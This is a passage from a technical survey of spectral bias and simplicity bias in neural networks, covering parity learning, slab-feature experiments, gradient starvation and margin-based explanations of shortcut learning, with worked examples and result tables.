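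A second design gives parallel subnetworks the inputs x, 2x, 4x and so on up to 128x. A wave of frequency 128 in x has frequency 1 in 128x, so the last subnetwork can learn it quickly. On an oscillating two-dimensional problem, eight such subnetworks succeeded where an ordinary network failed even with about eight times as many weights. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) instead matches the starting frequencies of Fourier features to the spectrum of the differential operator.

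A loss that includes derivatives can counteract spectral bias. Differentiating sin kx twice multiplies it by −k², so a squared loss on second derivatives weights an error at frequency k by k⁴. According to Xu and colleagues, derivatives in the loss speed up the learning of high frequencies but can make training unstable, and networks still generally learn low frequencies first.

A network can even learn high frequencies before low ones. In *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, Dolean multiplies each ReLU unit by a hat-shaped weight so that it affects only a short interval. For function fitting, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size. But when the loss was the energy of a differential equation, which contains the square of a first derivative, the same change made the model learn high frequencies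 quickly and low frequencies slowly. The spread of rates still grew with the square of the model's size, and correcting this required a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient before each step. The analysis covers shallow one-dimensional models in which only the outgoing weights are trained, although the improvement in function fitting persisted when the hidden layer was trained too.

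Other work also changes the optimizer. Adam uses only the gradient, whereas second-order methods also estimate the curvature of the loss and take longer steps in the nearly flat directions that gradient descent learns slowly. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes the delay at high frequencies to the lack of curvature information. *Physics-informed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (PIKANs) for noise-robust reconstruction of boiling heat flux* (2026) reports that quasi-Newton methods, which approximate the curvature, have improved on Adam by several orders of magnitude.

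The gain from a better optimizer depends on the architecture. In *RepNN* (2026), replacing Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that approximates second-order steps, lowered the test error from 0.0149 to 0.00154 for one network that maps functions to functions. For another design, the Fourier neural operator, the error fell only from 0.0277 to 0.0247, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. Xu and colleagues add that networks trained with quasi-Newton methods also learn low frequencies first, so a better optimizer can shrink the remaining error without changing the order in which the network learns frequencies.

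Richer training data does not always solve the problem either. When Ainslie and colleagues trained on inputs containing all frequencies equally, a deep linear network learned to solve their differential equation to machine precision, but the nonlinear networks still had errors. In a fully connected network with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, the slow patterns disappeared from the kernel when the researchers removed the terms linking one training sample to another. These terms play the same role as the cross-term in the two-position example.

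### Learning a better activation function

The remedies so far require some knowledge of the target's frequencies. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a 2025 follow-up to *Neural Redshift* by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, instead searches for a suitable bias automatically. The activation function strongly affects how complex a network's functions tend to be, so they let the activation's shape vary freely, defining it by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight segments.

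The search has two loops. The inner loop trains a small network from new random weights while the activation function stays fixed. The outer loop measures the loss on held-out examples and adjusts the activation function to reduce it. Once the search ends, the researchers freeze the activation function and train a new network with it normally. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks adjust their activation functions to fit the training data, whereas this search adjusts them to improve results on new data.

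On the image classification datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the learned activation functions did about as well as ReLU. A search that began from ReLU ended close to GELU, which many modern networks already use. ReLU therefore seems close to the best choice for these tasks, though the networks were small and fully connected. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* argues that the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task, so this result may not hold for all of them.

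The result changed when the same pictures became a regression task. The network had to output the class number itself, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the researchers rounded its answer to the nearest class. In CIFAR-10, automobiles are class 1 and trucks are class 9, so similar pictures can need very different outputs. The table gives the accuracy of networks with four hidden layers, as reported in the appendix to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*

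| Dataset | ReLU | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

More complex functions, as measured by total variation, were more accurate in the regression tasks but not in classification. This supports the view that ReLU networks were too simple for regression, although these tasks numbered the classes in a way few people would choose. Held-out data was not the main source of the gain. In a smaller test on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU, 56.7% with an activation function chosen to fit the training data, and 57.2% with one chosen on held-out data.

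Tabular data are a more practical case. Each column can hold a different kind of information, and a small change, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly. Boosted decision trees, which split the data at thresholds in single columns, often beat neural networks on such data. Across 16 real datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, but networks with learned activation functions matched them. The best networks had a separate learned activation function for each column and sometimes beat the trees. Like trees, these networks produced sharp boundaries aligned with the columns. But the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and on some, simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

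Learned activation functions helped most on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, where networks often fit the training data long before they generalize, a delay called grokking. On addition modulo 27, where sums wrap round to 0 at 27, networks with a learned function generalized about ten times faster than ReLU networks. The learned function looked like a sine wave, which suits a repeating pattern. A single function learned on 22 such tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. However, some networks with learned functions later overfitted and lost accuracy, while the ReLU networks that had generalized did not.

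### Why parity is hard

Parity is an extreme case of a complex target because it has no easy part to learn first. Suppose each of the 16 four-bit strings is labelled 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Of the eight strings that begin with 1, four have an odd number of ones (1000, 1011, 1101 and 1110) and four have an even number (1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111), so knowing the first bit leaves a 50% chance of either label. The same is true of any other bit, and even of any three bits together, because the fourth can still change the label.

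In most experiments, only some of the bits affect the label, and the network has to learn which ones. Suppose the label is the parity of the first and third bits, so that 1001 has label 1 and 1011 has label 0. A network that uses only some of the relevant bits, such as the first alone, does no better than guessing. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. There are 6 ways to choose two bits out of four, 12,870 ways to choose eight out of 16, and 705,432 ways to choose 11 out of 22.

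Paren compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, on parities of this type, in which half the bits count. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both reliably learned parities on 16-bit strings. There are 65,536 such strings, so both networks generalized from about an eighth of them. A preference for low sensitivity does not explain this, because a parity of eight bits has a sensitivity of 8, the same as an average random function of 16 bits. A bias towards rules with short descriptions fits the result better.

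With ten times as much data, the MLP could learn parities on 22-bit strings. More data made the transformer worse if the number of training steps stayed the same. When every batch contained new examples, the transformer failed on strings longer than 10 bits. The table gives its accuracy on training and test data, first with 10,000 steps and then with 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps (training / test) | 18 bits, scaled steps (training / test) | 22 bits, scaled steps (training / test) |
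|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% | 83.1% / 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% | 82.2% / 50.6% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 60.0% |
| 240,000 | not reported | 100% / 100% | 77.1% / 70.2% |

The transformer memorized its training set when trained on 2,400 examples for 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in the same number of steps, but it reached a perfect score after longer training. A network that fails on a complex target may therefore just need more training.

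Paren then mislabeled between 0% and 40% of the training examples and tested the networks on correct labels. The transformer tolerated wrong labels better than the MLP, which often memorized them. The MLP handled longer strings better, especially with more data. Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

The experiment cannot establish that, because the networks differed in other ways. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP and a lower learning rate. Unlike the MLP, it also used weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), which both discourage memorization. These settings may partly explain the transformer's tolerance of wrong labels.

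### How noisy inputs can favour a simpler function

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, added noise to the inputs instead. They computed each label from a clean bit string, flipped each bit with probability p, and trained networks on the noisy strings. They then tested whether the networks could label clean strings correctly, comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time.

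Transformers did well compared with LSTMs on two standard kinds of function. On the majority vote of three or five relevant bits among 20 to 50, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs when noise was moderate. Many transformers failed to learn the parity of four bits out of 20, but almost no LSTM learned it once the inputs were noisy.

Unusually, applying these functions to the noisy string gives the best possible guess of the original label. For parity, the guess is right whenever an even number of the relevant bits have flipped, which happens 70% of the time with four relevant bits and p = 0.1. A network that minimizes its error on noisy data therefore also learns the right function.

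Most functions lack this property. Let the label be 1 only when two bits are both 1, and let p = 0.3. When the noisy string is 11, the chance that the original was 11 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the better guess is 0. The best rule on noisy data is therefore to always answer 0, which is right 75% of the time. The true function scores 74.5% on noisy data but 100% on clean data, where the constant rule still scores 75%.

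Noise also tends to make the best rule less sensitive than the true function. Peters and colleagues proved this for the average random function on many bits. For 100 bits and p = 0.3, their formula gives an average sensitivity of about 24 for the best rule on noisy data and 50 for the true function. When they trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few relevant bits, most did nearly as well as possible on noisy data but failed on clean data. These failures alone are not evidence of simplicity bias, because a network without that bias would also learn the wrong function if it had a lower error on noisy data.

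They therefore looked for a function that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. Their function depends on 8 of 14 bits and equals 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of those bits are 1. With p = 0.2, the transformers moved towards the simpler alternative. The LSTMs also failed, but they did so by memorizing the training data.

Transformers could learn the complex function when Peters and colleagues added the term −λI to the loss, where I is the learned function's sensitivity and λ sets the strength. Because training minimizes the loss, this term rewards high sensitivity, and it works because it opposes the transformer's existing bias. The paper's abstract instead describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, which would push transformers further towards the simple function.

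The two-bit example shows why the strength matters. The constant rule has an error of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0, while the true function has an error of 0.255 and a sensitivity of 1. If the loss is the error minus λ times the sensitivity, the true function has a lower loss than the constant rule once λ exceeds 0.005. Above about 0.2, though, a rule that outputs 1 whenever the two bits match has the lowest loss. Its error is 0.46, but its sensitivity is 2, the highest possible. In the real experiment, too, transformers learned the true function only for a narrow range of λ.

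The term did not help when the true function was much less accurate on noisy data than the alternative. One such function equals 1 when at least two of four relevant bits are ones, which is true of 11 of the 16 combinations. With p = 0.32, the best rule on noisy data outputs 1 most of the time, and transformers typically failed to learn the true function at any strength of the term that was tried. The problem also requires a lot of noise. For the random functions, when p was below about 0.1, the true function was usually also the best rule on noisy data.

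## Relying only on the simplest feature

When a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label, a network may learn only the simple one. The best-known evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who designed datasets with many predictive features and found that networks responded only to the simplest. They called this extreme simplicity bias. Later theory explains part of the result and identifies conditions under which a network also learns the complex feature.

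### Linear and slab features

In the synthetic datasets, each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. For a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate across k separate stretches of the line. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces, which is one for a linear feature, four for a 5-slab feature and six for a 7-slab feature.

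Their main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. Each of the 50 determines the label on its own, so a network could use any one of them or combine them all. A second dataset, with one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features, tests whether the bias applies only to linear features. The researchers also rotated the inputs at random so that no feature corresponded to a single network input.

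### The randomization test

To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers replaced one feature's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. A fall in accuracy to 50% means the network depends entirely on that feature, and no change means the network does not need it. A network that gave two features an equal vote would score about 75% after a shuffle of either one, because the two would agree on half the examples and tie on the rest.

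Measuring accuracy alone could miss a weak influence that never changes the final answer, so the researchers also compared the network's raw output scores before and after shuffling.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

The table shows results for data in which every feature is highly predictive. The scores measure how well the network ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

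| Data | Simplest feature | Other features | Score after shuffling the simplest | Score after shuffling all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Linear | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic | 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joined images | Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Shuffling all the complex features at once left even the output scores essentially unchanged. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones.

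The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the simplest one, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. But with the linear feature present, networks did not use the slabs under four activation functions, three optimizers, dropout and weight decay. Starting weights ten times smaller or larger than usual made no difference either.

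The only change that helped was starting from a network that already used slabs. The researchers trained a network on 7-slab features alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When the trained weights made up half of the blend or less, the resulting network came to rely on the linear feature alone. With a larger share, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even the unblended network began to use the linear feature too, although it could already classify every example without it.

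### Digits joined to photographs

For the joined images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck. They trained four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images. All four relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

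This is a less exact test of simplicity than the slabs. Nobody counted the linear pieces that each half needs, so the claim that the digits are simpler rests on analogy. The digits are also slightly more predictive, since networks classify them almost perfectly. A preference for predictive features would therefore also explain why the network starts with the digit, but not why it ignores the photograph completely.

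### When the simple feature is less reliable

The next experiment made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. In 10% of examples, the linear feature took a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. Thresholding at zero classifies half of these correctly, so the linear feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each of which alone gives 100% accuracy.

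Shah and colleagues trained six sizes of fully connected network on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each. The best networks of each size scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. When the researchers removed the linear feature, accuracy rose to about 100%.

On the training data, the same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. A cut at zero would misclassify about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and any of the slab features would classify all of those correctly. The networks memorized most of them instead of using a slab feature. This is the paper's clearest evidence that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on an in-distribution test. The researchers note that the search over settings does not rule out a version of gradient descent that avoids the problem.

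### Small margins and adversarial examples

Relying on one feature also makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The size of the alteration needed depends on the margin, the distance from the input to the network's decision boundary.

Suppose 50 features each lie 0.1 on the correct side of their nearest cut. A network that uses only one of them gives the wrong answer once that feature moves more than 0.1 toward the cut. If a network weights all 50 equally, the smallest change that causes an error moves every feature by 0.1, a total distance of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. The advantage of using every feature therefore grows with the square root of the number of features.

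Shah and colleagues confirmed this weakness by searching for a single small change that would make a network fail when added to every input. The simplest feature accounted for at least 99% of the size of each change. Networks with different architectures were vulnerable to changes in nearly the same direction, which would explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another. The researchers conjecture that extreme simplicity bias also makes ordinary image networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but their experiments cover only the datasets they designed.

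Two standard remedies failed. The first was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. When the linear feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, because every member relied on that feature and made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help when all the features were 5-slabs, because different networks then relied on different features.

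The second was adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs. The researchers tried it on data with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features. A classifier that uses all 20 features could withstand changes of up to 0.62, and one that uses only the 5-slab features could withstand 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer used only the 5-slab features and learned to withstand changes of 0.25. When the changes used in training reached 0.30, training failed and the networks did no better than guessing.

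On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, and the paper reports that the networks still ignored the photographs. One column of its table, for accuracy after shuffling the photographs, is probably mislabelled. It shows about 50%, which would mean the networks relied on the photographs, but it shows the same figure for ordinary training, which conflicts with the paper's other results.

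### Why the slab feature gets no push

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simpler dataset with d inputs. The label y is +1 or −1, and the linear input x₁ equals y. The slab input x₂ is 0 for the negative class, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability for the positive class. The other inputs are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x).

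The outgoing weights vⱼ stay fixed at ±1/√k, and the incoming weights wⱼ start small and random. The theorem requires a number of training examples of at least order d². After a number of steps that does not grow with d, the network makes almost no errors on new examples, and with high probability its weights satisfy

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| ≤ C / (√(dk) log d),

where C is a constant. The weight on the linear input is thus larger than the weight on the slab input by a factor of at least order √d.

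This happens because the slab input's contributions to the gradient cancel. Each step changes an incoming weight in proportion to the average of y times that input over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear input, y·x₁ is always 1. For the slab input, y·x₂ is 0 in the negative class and equally often +1 and −1 in the positive class, so it averages about zero. The gradient of the loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with respect to f(x) stays the same size until y·f(x) reaches 1, and is zero after that. With learning rate η, y·f(x) gets close to 1 after about 4/η steps. By then the linear weight has nearly reached 2/√k, while the slab weight has barely moved.

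This cancellation depends on the slab feature's symmetry. If x₂ were +1 three times as often as −1 in the positive class, the average of y·x₂ over all examples would be 0.25, and the slab weight would initially grow about a quarter as fast as the linear weight. Many complex features in real data, including photographs of cars and trucks, probably have some linear correlation with the label. The joined images therefore suggest that a network can ignore a complex feature even without exact cancellation.

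### A broader theorem for linear features

That theorem covers one dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* for any data that meet three main conditions. The features must be independent once the label is known. Exactly one feature must separate the classes with a single cut, and its values must lie at least 1 away from zero on either side. At least one other feature must separate the classes with more cuts.

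The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, whose internal features change during training. If gradient flow converges, and some technical conditions hold, the trained network computes a multiple of

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁),

where x₁ is the linear feature and γ is the distance from zero to its nearest values. No other feature appears in the formula, however many there are.

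The network in this theorem can have the largest possible margin without contradicting the small margins that Shah and colleagues found, because the two results use different meanings of "margin". In the theorem, the margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training examples, which training maximizes for weights of a fixed total size. Resistance to attack depends on the other margin, which is how far an input must move before the answer changes. A single cut can produce large outputs from small weights even if a small change to the input would change the answer.

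Morwani and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real photographs. They passed each photograph through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features, leaving the ResNet unchanged. They identified a few directions in those features that largely determined the predictions, then replaced everything outside those directions with values from another photograph. Imagenette in the table is a small subset of ImageNet.

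| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after replacing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Joined digits and photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

The small networks therefore used only a few directions, although new networks trained on the remaining ones were also quite accurate. One direction can combine information about the bird and the background, so the Waterbirds network may not have used only the background. The replacement also changed the output scores by 25% to 39%, so the network was still somewhat sensitive to the other directions.

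### Data that no single cut can separate

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped the requirement for a linear feature. They studied two-layer networks with small starting weights and proved that, early in training, the units with the most influence settle into a few directions. These are the directions v, all of length 1, at which the following quantity is furthest from zero:

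G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ max(0, v · xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training examples. G(v) measures how strongly the output of a unit pointing in direction v goes together with the label. It does not depend on the number of units, so a wider network settles into the same few directions as a narrower one.

In one of Tsoy and Konstantinov's examples, two clusters of positive points lie on opposite sides of the origin, and two clusters of negative points lie at right angles to them. No single linear boundary separates the classes, and G picks out the four directions that point to the clusters. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that a wide network ends up using only these four directions, provided that a network with four units does, and they supported that assumption with simulations.

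They also trained a ResNet-18 on joined images from all ten classes, with each digit always paired with the same kind of object in training but paired at random in the test images. To measure how much the network's last layer still revealed about the photograph, they trained a linear classifier on that layer to name the object. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With light regularization, which discourages large weights, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization it did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. The last layer still contained the information about the photograph, but the digit features had grown so much stronger that this information was hard to use.

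An accuracy of 45% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so a network can keep some information about a feature that doesn't affect its predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, reporting that networks generally do pay attention to the photograph if the most important features are defined as those ranked highest by a spectral analysis. Neither finding contradicts the randomization test, because that test measures the effect on the output. But they suggest that Shah and colleagues' phrase "completely invariant" describes the networks' predictions better than their internal features.

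### A linear shortcut beside an XOR signal

In the theorems so far, the simple feature always predicts the label correctly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a shortcut that sometimes fails. Every input is +1 or −1. The true label is the XOR (exclusive or) of the first two inputs, a two-bit parity that is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. A network that copies the third input gets exactly those examples wrong.

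They analysed a two-layer ReLU network, training both layers on new examples at every step. In each unit, the weight on the shortcut soon takes the same sign as the outgoing weight and then grows exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially at this stage, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of √d for a network with d inputs.

Later in training, the shortcut suppresses the signal. With the logistic loss used here, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m = y·f(x). This factor is 0.5 when m = 0 and 0.007 when m = 5. Once the shortcut gives the ordinary examples a large m, they have almost no effect on the weights, and there are too few exceptions to make up for it.

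LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is far below 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as d grows. This holds after about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The theorem does not cover longer training, so the network might still learn the signal later.

If the exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network can eventually learn XOR. Its confidence in the shortcut, γ, stops growing when the ordinary examples and the exceptions have equal and opposite effects:

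(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) = λ/(1 + e^−γ), so γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

With 10% exceptions, γ is 2.2 and the network is 90% confident in the shortcut, which matches how often the shortcut is right. In an idealized model of a single unit, the exceptions still make the XOR weight grow at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ. If that weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight at time 18 with 10% exceptions, 84 with 1% and 571 with 0.1%. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

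Their simulations support the general pattern but not those exact times. In a run with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the signal stayed suppressed. With a large enough share of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It still kept the shortcut, in different units from the ones that learned XOR. The full proof covers only the case of very rare exceptions.

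### How far the result carries

Extreme simplicity bias is easiest to demonstrate when the features are independent given the label, because a researcher can then shuffle one without disturbing the others. In a photograph, a bird's shape and plumage vary together and occupy the same pixels, so shuffling only one may be impossible or may produce a bird that does not exist. A network that learns one may also pick up part of the other. The proof by Morwani and colleagues assumes independence, so it does not cover such cases. It also assumes that the linear feature has large values, which makes that feature highly available as well as simple.

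A network is also more likely to rely only on a simple feature when that feature is perfectly predictive. Shah and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, which a network can achieve with such a feature alone. Perfect predictivity is not necessary, since their networks also relied only on the 95% feature, but in the XOR simulations a network could go on to learn the complex feature when the simple one sometimes failed. Memorization may explain the difference. The networks with the 95% feature saw the same 40,000 examples repeatedly and could memorize the ones the feature got wrong. The XOR networks saw new examples at every step, so memorizing the exceptions would not have helped them. The features also differed in complexity, so this comparison is not conclusive, but Marty and colleagues also predict that more data moves learners from simple shortcuts to complex features.

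Whether a network relies on only the simplest feature seems to depend less on its size than on what it has already learned. Full-sized image networks trained from scratch on the joined images did so, although the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* notes that researchers have mostly measured simplicity bias in simple models with few inputs. Networks that had already learned slab features kept using them to some extent, and pretraining on varied photographs may have a similar effect. For example, the pretrained network that Roder and Schweighofer trained only on matching backgrounds strongly preferred the background but did not rely on it exclusively.

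## Why an easy feature displaces a more reliable one

Shah and colleagues showed, by removing the easy feature, that a network that has learned it could often learn a more reliable one too. Researchers have offered three explanations for why it often doesn't. In gradient starvation, the easy feature lowers the loss so much that little gradient remains for learning other features. The margin explanation is that training favours the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights, and a shortcut combined with memorized noise can need smaller weights than the core feature. The availability explanation is that networks rely on some features more than their predictive power justifies because those features are larger in the input or easier to extract. All three probably contribute, but they apply to different loss functions and datasets.

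### Gradient starvation

For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the network's answer is right. As in the XOR model, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), so it shrinks as the margin grows.

Suppose a linear model has two inputs that always have the same sign as the label, one with values ±3 and the other ±1, and both weights start at zero. The larger input's weight grows three times as fast, and the input itself is three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the margin as the smaller input, or 90% of the total, throughout training. The last two columns compare the smaller input's contribution with what it would be if the model trained on that input alone.

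| Training time | Margin | Gradient, 1/(1 + e^m) | Smaller input's contribution | Its contribution if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

Both inputs are perfectly predictive, but by time 100 the gradient has shrunk to about 1/500 of its initial size, and the weight on the smaller input has almost stopped growing.

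*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because learning the common one has already removed most of the gradient.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

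One theorem about this displacement covers networks with a fixed kernel. It treats the kernel's main patterns as features, each with a strength. When two features are weakly coupled, so that training on one affects the other, increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof concerns only the response at the end of training and, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

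If an easy feature crowds out others by making the network very confident, penalizing large outputs should help the network learn the others. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's output f(x), equal to (λ/2)·f(x)², which they call spectral decoupling. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The colour of each digit matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%.

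The penalized network had still learned the colour. On coloured images with the digits removed, both networks scored 9.4%, which means both followed the colour. But the penalized network was much less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

This supports the proposed mechanism, but Colored MNIST is a poor example of an easy feature displacing a more reliable one, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts them only 75% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty.

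Gradient starvation alone does not explain why a network keeps a shortcut that sometimes fails. An example that the shortcut gets wrong, with a margin of −4, has a gradient of 0.98, about 55 times that of an ordinary example with a margin of 4. These exceptions therefore still strongly affect the weights, and the network could fit them by learning the core feature. The margin explanation describes another way to fit them.

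### The drive for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on examples with 300 inputs. One input is the core feature, which always equals the label. Another is a shortcut multiplied by 10, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 inputs are random noise.

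With 1,000 training examples and the logistic loss, the model classified all the training data correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. The training loss was around 10^−9, so the model had not got stuck at a poor fit. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where the shortcut failed. Both features are linear, so they are equally simple when measured by the number of linear pieces.

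Puli and colleagues attribute this to the solution that gradient descent approaches on such data. When a linear model can separate the classes, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margins grow. The direction of the weights then approaches that of the max-margin solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin on every ordinary example.

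The model would then misclassify the exceptions, but it can memorize them using the noise inputs. If the weights on the noise inputs copy the noise in one example, that example's margin rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d. The margins of other examples change by only about √d, because their noise is unrelated. With enough noise inputs, the model can fit a few exceptions using small weights, with little effect on the rest.

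A simplified calculation shows when this is cheaper. Suppose there are k exceptions, each with noise of squared length 300 that does not overlap with the noise in any other example. Let B be the shortcut's scale, and let c and 1 − c be the margins that the core feature and the shortcut contribute to an ordinary example. On an exception the shortcut counts against the right answer, so the noise has to supply 2(1 − c). The sum of squared weights is

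c² + (1 − c)²/B² + 4k(1 − c)²/300.

It is smallest when c = q/(1 + q), with q = 1/B² + 4k/300.

| Scale of shortcut, B | Exceptions, k | Core feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The shortcut outweighs the more reliable feature when the shortcut is large and has few exceptions. In the first row, a new exception gets a margin of about 0.13 − 0.87 = −0.74, so the model almost always gets it wrong. The noise it memorized in training does not help with new examples.

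Under similar conditions, the theorem by Puli and colleagues shows that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature. The exceptions must be under a tenth of the data, the shortcut's scale must be above a multiple of √(d/k), and d must be at least a multiple of k log 3n. Here d is the total number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so reliance on a shortcut does not require an oversized model.

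The theorem may not cover the experiment. The experiment had about 100 exceptions, which in the table is enough to favor the core feature. Real noise also overlaps between examples, which makes them harder to memorize. The network learns the larger input first, and 50,000 epochs may not have been enough to undo that early advantage, so the max-margin solution may not explain the whole result.

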